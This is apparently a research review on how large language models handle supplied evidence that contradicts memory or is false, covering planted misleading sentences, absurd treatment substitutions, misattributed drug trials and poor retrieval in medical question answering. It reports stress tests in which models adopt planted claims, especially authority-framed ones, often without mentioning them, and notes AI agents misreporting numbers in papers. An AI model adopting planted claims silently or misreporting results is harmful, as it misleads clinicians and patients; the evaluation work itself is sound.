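The most direct test is to give a model a text that contradicts what it has learned. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) did this with 250 published cancer trials. Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the result, changing as little else as possible, and asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each trial had met its main goal.

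The models gave the answer in the altered abstract 96% to 99% of the time. In a harder version, the prompt also included the original paper's DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication, because it might trigger recall of the real result. Accuracy in this version was 95% to 99%.

This test is convincing only if the models had some memory of the trials. Given only the title, they were right 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% given only the DOI, which is not far above the 58% they would have scored by always answering "positive." Titles can contain hints, but few of these stated the outcome, since only 13 of the 250 needed editing when the result was reversed. The models therefore probably recognized some of the trials. Nearly all the altered abstracts kept their original titles, so the models had a cue to the real result and still answered according to the altered text.

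The exceptions were mostly failed trials that Windisch had rewritten as successes. Claude labeled about 8% of these negative, and about 10% when it also had the DOI, a difference small enough to be chance. In some of these cases Claude may have relied on its memory of the trial over the edited abstract, although the edits can also leave other discouraging results in an abstract.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, directly compared contradictory evidence with missing evidence in a non-medical study. They wrote short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures, and asked three models to label each person's occupation, age group and country using only the text. One kind of text contradicted the facts about the famous person, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Another left out the information, so the correct label was "cannot determine."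 For comparison, they also used each text with invented names.

The models recognized 93% to 99% of the public figures. But when the text contradicted what they had learned about a person, none of them ever gave the remembered label, across about 2,000 prompts per model that used the famous names. This was true even when the text only implied the person's details, for example by giving a birth year instead of an age.

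When the text didn't indicate a person's occupation, age group or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age group in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did so with the invented names. For example, it labeled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when the text said only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Of its 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the famous person, so almost all of them would be knowledge-based correct in the terms used here, and a grader who checked only the facts would have found almost nothing wrong.

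The conflict in this experiment is weaker than it appears. A plumber in Winnipeg could be named Sheryl Crow, so a model can follow the text without contradicting anything it learned about the singer. Windisch's test is stricter because each altered abstract reports a false result for a real trial. (Following a false text is a different failure from overriding sound evidence, as experiments with false evidence in medical questions show.) Still, the two studies agree, whereas the much older models that Longpre and colleagues tested often gave the memorized answer despite an edited passage.

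### Evidence, training and task

Much of the disagreement between these studies can be explained by whether the evidence was sufficient. Wang and Song kept the model, the name and the question the same and changed only the text, and GPT-5.6 Luna's use of memory rose from zero to as much as 17%. The interviews in *EviDial* mostly lacked the needed information. The MedAgent-R1 experiment is also a case of missing evidence, because an irrelevant passage contains nothing useful and the model must still answer the exam question. None of these results shows a model rejecting a clear and sound statement because it remembered something else.

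Sufficiency can't be the whole explanation, because two of Wang and Song's three models never filled the gaps. Training probably accounts for part of the difference. The best evidence for this comes from MedAgent-R1, in which two versions with the same starting point and search tools depended on their evidence to very different degrees after training with different rewards.

Wang and Song found a similar effect from instructions alone. Adding a sentence that promised a bonus for specific labels raised GPT-5.6 Luna's use of remembered occupations from 17.0% to 29.3%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed raised it to 25.7%. The warning seems to encourage more care, but a model that treats accuracy as being right about the world has a reason to answer from memory. Neither sentence had an appreciable effect when the text contradicted the memory, so pressure to answer seems to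 matter mainly when the text leaves information out. Adding a reminder that the person might merely share a famous person's name eliminated the remembered labels.

The task may matter too, but the evidence for this is thinner. Windisch asked models what a text reported, as did Wang and Song, so the models only had to follow the text. A diagnosis usually goes beyond what the record states, so the model must also draw on its medical knowledge. That leaves more room for it to choose a familiar diagnosis, such as a heart attack in a man of 60 with chest pain, over the less common one that the findings support. But Wang and Song's models didn't revert to memory when they had to infer a person's details from clues. Settling this would require giving the same models the same evidence and varying only the task, which nobody has done yet.

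### Outdated guidelines

Medical guidelines change, and a model may have learned the old version, so they can be used to test memory against evidence. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired each of 195 current recommendations on diabetes and infectious diseases with an "outdated" version that contradicted it. They had a language model write 4,290 patient scenarios, each proposing one of the two versions, and asked seven models whether to accept the proposed advice.

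GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 27.8%. The models seem to have retained the old guidelines and failed to update.

But Wu and colleagues invented the outdated versions by changing details of the current ones, such as an age limit, a diagnostic threshold or the recommended drug. Most of these versions were probably never in any guideline, so a model that accepted one was not necessarily remembering anything. A tendency to agree with whatever the scenario proposed would produce the same result. The scores fit that explanation fairly well. Ministral-8B rejected the most outdated advice (80%), but its overall score implies that it accepted no more than about 40% of the current advice, so it seems to have been more likely to reject advice in general.

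Wu and colleagues also supplied evidence by retrieving two current recommendations for each scenario. The search found the right one 92% of the time. All the models given these recommendations accepted more of the current advice, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting the outdated advice. Among the pairs where Llama-3-8B accepted at least one version, the share where it accepted both rose from 45% without retrieval to 70% with it.

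In many of these cases, a model must have accepted advice that contradicted a sound recommendation in its prompt. That is a harmful override by the definition used here, and the clearest example in any of these studies. Memory is an unlikely cause, though, because the wrong advice was in the scenario itself. It often differed from the retrieved recommendation by a single number or phrase, so a small model could easily have thought the two agreed. Further training to prefer the current advice, combined with retrieval, reduced the share of pairs in which Llama-3-8B accepted both versions to 26%.

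A proper test would use advice that doctors once followed. Intensive control of blood sugar in critically ill patients is a good candidate because early evidence favored it and a large trial later found that it increased deaths. The experimenter would first ask the model for a recommendation without giving it any evidence, and keep only the questions on which it gave the old advice. She would then supply the newer guideline and count how often the model still gave the old advice.

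## What do models do when the supplied evidence is false or misleading?

Recent models usually follow a text that states an answer plainly. In several 2026 experiments, researchers planted false or misleading evidence in medical questions to see how often models would give evidence-misled answers. The models often accepted the evidence, even when it was absurd. Researchers disagree about how far a model should trust evidence that it has reason to doubt. A score for following the evidence can't settle this question, because it counts both evidence-based correct and evidence-misled answers as following the evidence.

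### Trials of bowling balls and poisons

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a dataset called MedCounterFact from real clinical trials. They started with 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, in which experts combine the results of all the relevant trials of a treatment. Each question asks whether some outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another. The supplied evidence is a set of curated documents, usually one to three trial reports. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports and left everything else alone, including the results. The replacements were of four kinds:

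- nonsense words such as "blirbex," about which a model can't have learned anything
- real medical treatments, usually for a different condition
- everyday objects, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- toxic substances, including poisons and illegal drugs

This produced 809 altered questions. There would have been 812, but GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions.

The main measure is the *evidence adherence rate*, the share of answers that match the experts' answer to the original question. For unaltered questions, this is accuracy. For altered questions, a match usually means that the model read the results correctly but treated the replacement as a real treatment, so a high rate isn't necessarily good. The models could also answer "uncertain."

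Mo and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model. The models answered "uncertain" fairly often without the trial reports, but when given the reports, they gave much the same answers about the replacements as about the real treatments. Telling them to act as an experienced clinician made no difference.

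A more pointed instruction told the models to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean toward "uncertain" if it seemed implausible. Even then, replacing the real treatment raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. The models were somewhat more cautious when the replacement was a toxic substance or a mismatched medical treatment, but everyday objects had little effect. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 was no more sensitive to the replacements than the 8-billion-parameter version, and medical training didn't make HuatuoGPT more sensitive either.

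Some of this behavior is reasonable, though reporting the benefits of a poison without comment is much harder to defend. New drugs often have names that look like nonsense, so an unfamiliar name like "blirbex" gives a model little reason to doubt a trial. The models were also asked what the evidence shows, and an answer that repeats the results describes the documents accurately. In addition, the original answer to 46% of the questions was "no difference," which may well be true when a bowling ball is compared with a placebo. The adherence rate therefore overstates how many answers were evidence-misled.

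Mo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the models' written reasoning to see whether they noticed anything odd. Its labels matched human labels on 90% of a sample of 70. The models rarely pointed out that a replacement was not a plausible treatment, and almost never did so once they had the trial reports. Sometimes they explained the problem away, as when one response suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Without the reports, the rate of this kind of indirect recognition was often above 80% for everyday objects, but it fell sharply when the reports were added. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses with the reports showed no recognition.

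Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of each word. When the model read an altered report about a toaster, the classifier labeled "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word through unrelated sentences from trial reports. They conclude that the evidence overwrote the model's knowledge of toasters. The classifier may instead have detected that the word played the role of a treatment in the report, which a reader who knows what a toaster is would also notice. The case study also covers only one word in one model.

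### One false sentence

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested falsehoods that are easier to believe than MedCounterFact's deliberately strange replacements. It took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing medical and general test sets. A language model first screened out questions for which a false claim couldn't plausibly support each wrong option without changing the correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one sentence for each option, true for the correct option and misleading for the others. This produced 48,889 wrong options, each paired with a misleading sentence.

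In the main test, a model answers each question twice, once as written and once with a single misleading sentence added. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. Most of the models came out between February and April 2026. For the four models tested at two levels, the table gives the higher one.

| Model | Accuracy without the false sentence | Accuracy with it | Correct answers that became wrong | Correct answers that switched to the planted option |
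|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 54.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 44.8% |

Across all 11 configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On average, 51.5% of previously correct answers became wrong, and 45.4% switched to the option that the false sentence supported. That 45.4% is evidence-misled and the remaining 6.1% is hallucinated when judged against the added sentence, but all 51.5% is hallucinated when judged against the original question alone.

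The most accurate model was one of the easiest to mislead. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 lost 39.6% of its correct answers without reasoning and 36.1% with it, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's losses rose from 37.5% to 54.0% when it reasoned more.

The apparent source of a false claim strongly affected how often models abandoned a correct answer. False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a hospital protocol, overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for claims with no source and 18.5% for claims attributed to the patient. The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues reassigned the sources among a sample of the same questions, so the questions themselves don't explain it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a separate study by Klang and colleagues, which similarly found that models were especially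 likely to accept harmful fabrications when the wording resembled authoritative clinical prose.

The kind of falsehood seemed to matter too:

| What the false sentence does | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Invents an exception to standard care, such as a reason not to give a drug | 64.1% |
| Invents or shifts a numerical threshold | 60.9% |
| Reverses a relationship or the order of events | 53.4% |
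| Reinterprets one of the patient's findings to fit the wrong option | 50.4% |
| Makes an irrelevant detail look important | 20.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that false rules do the most damage. This is plausible because a rule can settle a question by itself, unlike a stray detail. But in a later study of the same questions, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) found that the kind of claim had no effect comparable to that of its source. They also point out that the kind of claim and its source are confounded in the dataset, so part of the difference between the rows may reflect the sources to which the claims were attributed.

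In a second test, the models saw the sentences for all the options, including the true one. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added sentences, although 18.7% of the answers that had been correct still became wrong. This share ranged from 4.2% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning to 52.0% for MedGemma. A false claim did much less damage when the model also had a true one to compare it with, at least for the stronger models. One-sided evidence, such as a single bad passage returned by a search, is therefore the greater danger.

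### How harmful were the wrong answers?

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries reviewed 89 responses from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panel put 34 responses (38%) in the worst category, for answers that were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. Another 41 were wrong but had low or moderate potential for harm. Only 5 gave the correct answer and rejected the false claim.

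These percentages don't apply to the models' answers in general, because the sample seems to contain more failures than usual. At least 75 of the 89 responses (84%) were wrong, whereas the same three models got 47% to 70% of all the questions wrong when given a false sentence. The percentages also depend on Zhou and colleagues' decision to use the more serious rating when two reviewers disagreed. If a response counted in the worst category only when both reviewers put it there, that category's share would fall from 38% to 20%.

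The panel also checked the questions and found that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added in 84% of them, and that the sentence was clearly false in 73%. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore be defensible, and the reported rates of misled answers are probably a little too high. Doubtful questions don't explain the harm ratings, though, because 45% of the 65 responses to clearly false claims were in the worst harm category.

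### Simply asserting the answer

Linzmayer and Elhadad asked whether a model needs false evidence to go wrong or will accept a wrong answer with no evidence. To 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions, they added either the original false claim for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the same option was correct. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and gpt-oss-120b, which show their full reasoning, and GPT-5.4, which doesn't.

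| Model | Chose the planted option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often. This complicates the category of evidence-misled answers, because an assertion gives the model nothing to weigh. Some of the effect of false evidence may come from effectively telling the model which answer to give. Automatic grading could easily miss the difference between an assertion and evidence, since "option B is correct" entails the answer B and an NLI checker might well count it as support. The exam format may also encourage models to follow assertions, because a sentence that names an option looks like a hint from whoever set the question.

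The models deferred more to some sources than to others. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the planted option rose by 71 percentage points when an authority made the assertion, by 53 when the assertion had no source, and by 4 when it came from the patient. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a related failure, in which pressure in a clinical setting makes a model give up a correct belief.

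A doctor reading the answer often couldn't tell that the planted sentence had influenced it. On 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the sentence. Where the reasoning was visible, it mentioned the sentence 81% to 98% of the time. The final answers mentioned the false claim 46% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, but the bare assertion only 7% to 27% of the time. Of the final answers that didn't mention the assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted it, compared with 2% to 15% of those that didn't mention the false claim. When an answer doesn't mention a planted sentence, the model may therefore have either adopted or resisted it, and the doctor wouldn't know which kind of sentence had been planted.

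Mentioning a claim is also different from doubting it. The reasoning in MedCounterFact usually discussed the replacement treatments at length, but rarely questioned them.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still gave the planted answer, the influence must have been in the reasoning it had already written. The planted answer typically reached a 50% probability about 35% of the way through the reasoning when the planted sentence was a false claim, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. False evidence seems to change how the model interprets the case, while an assertion has its effect closer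 to the conclusion. The test covered one small model, and the researchers didn't compare these cases with ordinary reasoning, in which a model might also settle on its answer late.

### A misleading finding in the patient's record

False evidence can also concern the patient. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. A model receives one finding at a time, along with a list of ten possible diagnoses, and after each finding it either waits for the next or gives a final diagnosis. Every case has a point at which the findings so far rule out all the diagnoses but the correct one, and a case was included only if three language models agreed on that point.

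For 318 cases, the researchers picked one of the wrong diagnoses and wrote a weak and a strong version of an extra finding that favored it, keeping the versions otherwise as similar as possible. In one case, the patient had a ball of fungus in his middle ear, and the extra finding suggested a build-up of fluid. Fluid was plausible until a tissue sample showed the fungus, and that sample still settled the diagnosis despite the extra finding.

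Feng and colleagues tested nine models dating from 2025 to August 2026: four sizes of Qwen3, plus Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6. When the misleading finding came early, the strong version reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 percentage points relative to the weak version. Qwen3.6-27B (26.7 points) and Qwen3.8-27B (25.1) had the largest drops. The full effect of adding a strong misleading finding could be larger, because the study compared it with a weaker one and not with an unaltered case.

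Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell the least, but it was already low. In the main experiment, the model answered too early in 99.1% of cases and was right only about 11% of the time, so the small drop isn't a sign that it resisted the misleading finding.

A diagnosis in this test is final, so a model that answers early never sees the decisive finding. That could explain the lower accuracy even if the extra finding has no lasting effect on how the model weighs the evidence. So Feng and colleagues ran separate tests in which the models saw all the findings, and measured the probability of each diagnosis. The probability of the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points higher with the strong version than with the weak one. In another set of runs, where the extra finding came just after the decisive one, the strong version made the models 3.9 to 17.9 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis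 first after seeing all the findings.

Before the decisive finding, a model should take a strong misleading finding seriously, as a doctor would. Afterward, some loss of confidence might still be reasonable, since real tests can be wrong. But immediately after the decisive finding, the strong version of the misleading finding raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by a median of 26 points more than the weak version, which is hard to justify when earlier findings had already ruled that diagnosis out. Some of these models are also easily swayed by text with no diagnostic value. Replacing a repeated old finding with an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, changed the next response in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Random instability wouldn't explain the main result, however, because the strong version had a worse effect than the weak one in all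 nine models and on all five of the study's main measures.

The wrong answers in this test are hallucinated if judged against the whole record, but some may be evidence-misled if judged only against the findings the model had seen when it answered.

### Should a model follow evidence it has reason to doubt?

One view is that a model should stick closely to the documents it is given. A doctor can then check its answers against the text and decide separately whether to trust the text. She can't check them this way if the model adjusts its answers to fit its training without any indication. Adherence also matters most when a trial overturns accepted practice. Such evidence is the most valuable kind, but it will contradict what the model learned in training, and a model that rejects it will make harmful overrides.

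The opposing view is that a model should resist implausible or dangerous evidence. Mo and colleagues agree that adherence is usually desirable, but they observe that a health-care provider would question an improbable study and that the models they tested hardly ever did. They don't propose a general rule for when a model should question its evidence. The case for resistance is stronger when a patient is using the model, because there may be no doctor to check the source. Sambara, Pu and colleagues write in *MedRedFlag* that patients often unknowingly include false assumptions in their questions, and that a safe reply typically addresses the misconception before the patient's underlying concern.

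Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model can distinguish a false claim from one that is surprising but true. In many of these experiments, it probably could have. The models had prior knowledge of what a bowling ball was, and in MedMisBench each misled model had just answered the same question correctly. But a model has no reliable knowledge against which to check claims about a new drug or guideline, so resisting them based on memory would help little and could do harm.

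Warning a model that the evidence may be false reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added context might be false and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, but it was still 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Letting a model search the web helped more in a small test on very hard questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 22 of 27 correct answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved less, losing about 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. Search also lets a model cite a source when it rejects a claim, and a doctor can check that source.

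A model can also report what a document states and explain why the reader should doubt it. For example, the answer "These trials report a benefit, but the treatment they name is a poison" is faithful to the documents and safe for the patient. Multiple-choice tests give no credit for such an answer, although the reasoning in MedCounterFact suggests that few of the models would have given it.

Requiring citations is not enough to make an answer safe. Feng and colleagues built a system in which a model must support its diagnosis with exact quotations from the patient's record before it can answer. A separate call to the same model reviews the diagnosis, and both steps draw on a reference collection about easily confused diseases. When given strong misleading findings, the five models tested gave the planted diagnosis 27% to 66% of the time on their own and 6% to 16% of the time with the system.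 An exact quotation of an invented finding would still pass the citation check, so the improvement more likely came from the review, the reference collection and waiting for more findings than from the citation requirement.

### Why a reward for adherence is not enough

An adherence score counts how often a model gives the answer that its evidence supports:

adherence rate = (sound evidence followed + misleading evidence followed) / all cases

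Suppose three models each diagnose 100 invented cases. The evidence points to the right diagnosis in 90 of them and to a wrong one in the other 10. Model A always follows the evidence. Model B follows the evidence when it is sound and still makes the correct diagnosis when it is misleading. Model C follows all the misleading evidence, and it also goes against sound evidence in 10 cases and gets those wrong.

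| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based correct | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Evidence-misled | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Knowledge-based correct | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Adherence rate** | **100%** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **100%** | **80%** |

Model A has the highest adherence rate, even though Model B makes no mistakes. Model C has the same adherence rate as Model B but is wrong in a fifth of its cases. Training that rewarded adherence alone would push Model B toward Model A, turning Model B's 10 knowledge-based correct diagnoses into evidence-misled ones.

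MedCounterFact's main measure has the same ambiguity, because readers must know which trials are real to tell whether a high score is good. Rewarding correctness as well, as EvidenceRL does, can separate the two outcomes during training, but if nearly all the training records are sound, the model rarely encounters bad evidence that it should resist.

A score for resistance alone has the opposite flaw, because a model that ignored every added sentence would do perfectly on MedMisBench's main test but would also ignore a new guideline. A fair test has to include both sound and misleading evidence for the same questions and report the results separately. Linzmayer and Elhadad came close to this by also adding true claims and true assertions to their questions. All three models then chose the correct option more than 88% of the time. When the claims were false, GPT-5.4 followed them 21% of the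 time and the DeepSeek model 63%. Some of the difference between true and false additions reflects questions that the models could already answer correctly, so the test would be more informative if it counted sound evidence only when it contradicted a model's original answer.

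## How does accurate evidence lead to a wrong diagnosis?

The experiments above supplied false evidence, but accurate evidence can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. It may concern a different drug or patient. A search may return unhelpful passages, or the model may rely on the wrong ones. The model may also fail to combine the findings in a patient's record, even when the record contains every finding a doctor would need. Graders would label most of these errors evidence-misled or hallucinated, but a hospital would fix each problem differently, and the labels don't show which one occurred.

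### Evidence about a different drug

Suppose a doctor asks a RAG system whether drug A, a new treatment, helps patients with heart failure. The search finds no trial of drug A but finds a genuine trial of drug B, a related treatment. The model replies that the evidence is encouraging, because in a trial of 1,200 patients with heart failure, treatment reduced hospital admissions by 21%. It cites the trial of drug B.

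Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, study an error in which a model presents clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. They point out that such an answer can pass every automatic check for hallucination, faithfulness and citations, because each claim comes from a real document.

The invented reply shows how this can happen. Many checkers split an answer into separate claims and compare each one with the sources. This is useful because, as *MedRAGChecker* (2026) explains, a single score for a long answer can hide one dangerous mistake. Here the checker would extract two claims, that the trial had 1,200 patients with heart failure and that treatment reduced admissions by 21%. The passage supports both. Neither claim names a drug, because the doctor had already named it in her question, so there is no mismatch to detect. If the checker had written the second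 claim as "drug A reduced admissions by 21%," a good NLI model should have rejected it.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models, which made the error in 8% to 87% of cases under the conditions most likely to cause it. Fine-tuning on medical or biomedical text did not prevent the error, and models trained this way reached 86.7%. These rates come from cases built to provoke the error, so they don't show how often it happens in practice. The researchers' measurement of a RAG system already in use is a better guide. That system made the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58 of them. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because less is published about them and a search is more likely to return documents about related drugs.

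The researchers also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then no longer misattributed any evidence, but they made up evidence instead. The presence of the wrong drug's trial therefore determined the kind of error, but the underlying problem seems to be that the models answered without evidence about the right drug. If an answer is wrong, removing the passage could change its label from evidence-misled to hallucinated without fixing that problem.

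The label also depends on whether the grader notices the switch. If she doesn't, she will call a wrong answer evidence-misled and a right one evidence-based correct. If she does, she will call the same answers hallucinated and knowledge-based correct. Drug A may well work, so the rates Caruzzo and colleagues report don't measure how often the answers are wrong.

### Real findings in the wrong place

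A similar mistake could produce a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the record of the man with the aortic dissection mentions that his brother once had a heart attack, with a raised troponin and an abnormal ECG. If a model writes "the raised troponin and abnormal ECG suggest a heart attack", it is citing findings that are in the record but belong to the brother. A checker that looks only for whether the findings are in the record will label the diagnosis evidence-misled. A doctor would call it hallucinated, because nothing about the patient himself supports a heart attack over a dissection. The creatine kinase value described earlier, which belonged to another enzyme, was the same type of mistake. Caruzzo and colleagues studied questions about drugs, so their rates don't show how common this is in diagnosis.

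Misplaced facts may be more common than invented ones, at least in some kinds of writing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared the numbers in scientific papers written by AI agents with the agents' own files. Of the numbers that the files didn't support as reported, an estimated 81% appeared in the files as a different quantity. One paper, for example, reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. The 81% is approximate, since an annotator who relabeled 20 claims matched only 75% of the original labels. Every change was to "wrong source," so the original labels may have understated how often numbers were misplaced.

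An accurate fact can also mislead when the model takes it out of context. *Position*, a 2025 paper on medical RAG, argues that a response can be misleading even if every sentence in it is factual. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly judged a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28 ng/mL, to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which was not the right limit for the question. Judged against the passage, the answer is evidence-misled, although the passage contained no error.

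In another case, a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, and GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard single dose, but they were testing other things. A grader who searched the passages for "400 mg" would find plenty of text that seemed to support the answer.

### Poor passages and poor choices among them

The November 2025 expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues is the most detailed study of how retrieval goes wrong in medicine. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered the 200 questions with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. The 18 experts made 80,502 judgments about the retrieved passages, the models' citations and the answers. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a fact that a good answer needed.

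The 16 passages the search retrieved for each question together supported only 33% of the essential facts. The figure was 40% for patients' own questions and 26% for exam-style cases, which are closer to diagnosis. For 82% of the exam-style cases, the top-ranked passage was irrelevant. Kim and colleagues suggest that the long histories and lists of symptoms in these cases make the right passages harder to find. Two other search programs did not consistently improve accuracy in later tests, so the problem isn't limited to the one they chose.

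The models then chose poorly from the retrieved passages, citing more irrelevant than relevant ones. About 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 43% and 28%. Both models still chose better than chance, since 22% of all the retrieved passages were relevant.

The answers got slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval, or by 12 answers out of 200. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, which is only two answers and could easily be chance. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. A clearer pattern appears in how many of the essential facts the answers covered, depending on what happened to the passages that supported those facts:

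| Passage supporting the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

When the search missed a fact, the models were less likely to mention it than when they answered from memory. The passages the search did return seem to have kept the models from using facts they could otherwise produce. The first two rows are harder to interpret, because a model that includes a fact in its answer is also more likely to cite the passage that supports it.

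Retrieval could change which question a model answered. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness when answering without retrieval, but described the length of the flu season when answering with it, probably because the retrieved passages discussed historical trends in whole populations.

Most statements that cited an irrelevant passage were still true. For GPT-4o, 95.2% of them were true, compared with 97.1% of statements that cited a relevant passage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%. Many of the true statements with irrelevant citations would probably count as knowledge-based correct, but some would not. The experts judged relevance only by the essential facts, so a passage they marked irrelevant could still support a minor point.

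A wrong diagnosis after a poor search counts as hallucinated if the passages favor no diagnosis and evidence-misled if they happen to favor the wrong one. As the override calculation showed, a hallucinated label doesn't reveal whether the search or the model was at fault, and an evidence-misled label may not either. Suppose a patient has an aortic dissection, and the search returns one passage about dissection and another about heart attacks. If the model answers "heart attack" and cites only the second passage, a grader who checks only the citation will label the answer evidence-misled without seeing that the search also returned a better passage.

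GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, so the results for selection and answer quality may not apply to current models. The retrieval results are less dated because neither model influenced what the separate search program found. Kim and colleagues later found that GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with plain RAG, which suggests that poor passages can still harm a much stronger model.

Other models have had similar trouble selecting relevant evidence outside medicine. *GaRAGe* (2025) tested several leading models of the time on general questions with labeled passages. The best F1 score for attributing answers to relevant sources was 58.9 out of 100. When none of the passages was relevant, the best model declined to answer only 31% of the time.

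### Findings that are present but not combined

Doctors often have to tell apart patients whose results look alike and recognize the same disease in patients whose results look different. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this with intensive-care records. The model receives the name of one disease and a patient's record, given as a list of 448 measurements and other facts, with no retrieval. It must answer yes or no to whether the patient has the disease, and hospital codes determine the correct answer.

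Yu and colleagues paired the patients. For each of 200 diseases, they found the 20 items that best predict it and calculated how far apart any two patients are on those items. In a *divergence* pair, the patients are similar but only one has the disease. In a *convergence* pair, both have the disease but their results are very different. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both patients.

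One divergence pair consists of a patient with bacterial pneumonia and a similar patient with a flare of lupus, an autoimmune disease. The second patient had antibodies against DNA and a low level of the immune protein C3, which together point to lupus. GPT-4 recognized the pneumonia in the first patient but gave the second a similar diagnosis.

The 13 models tested, which range from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, were right about both patients in 20% to 37% of the divergence pairs. Flipping a coin for each patient would score 25%, and five of the models did worse. GPT-4o did best, but it was right about both patients in only 37% of the pairs, even though it was right about 68% of the individual patients. Scores for individual patients can be misleading here, because a model that always gives two similar patients the same answer will be right about half the patients and fail every pair.

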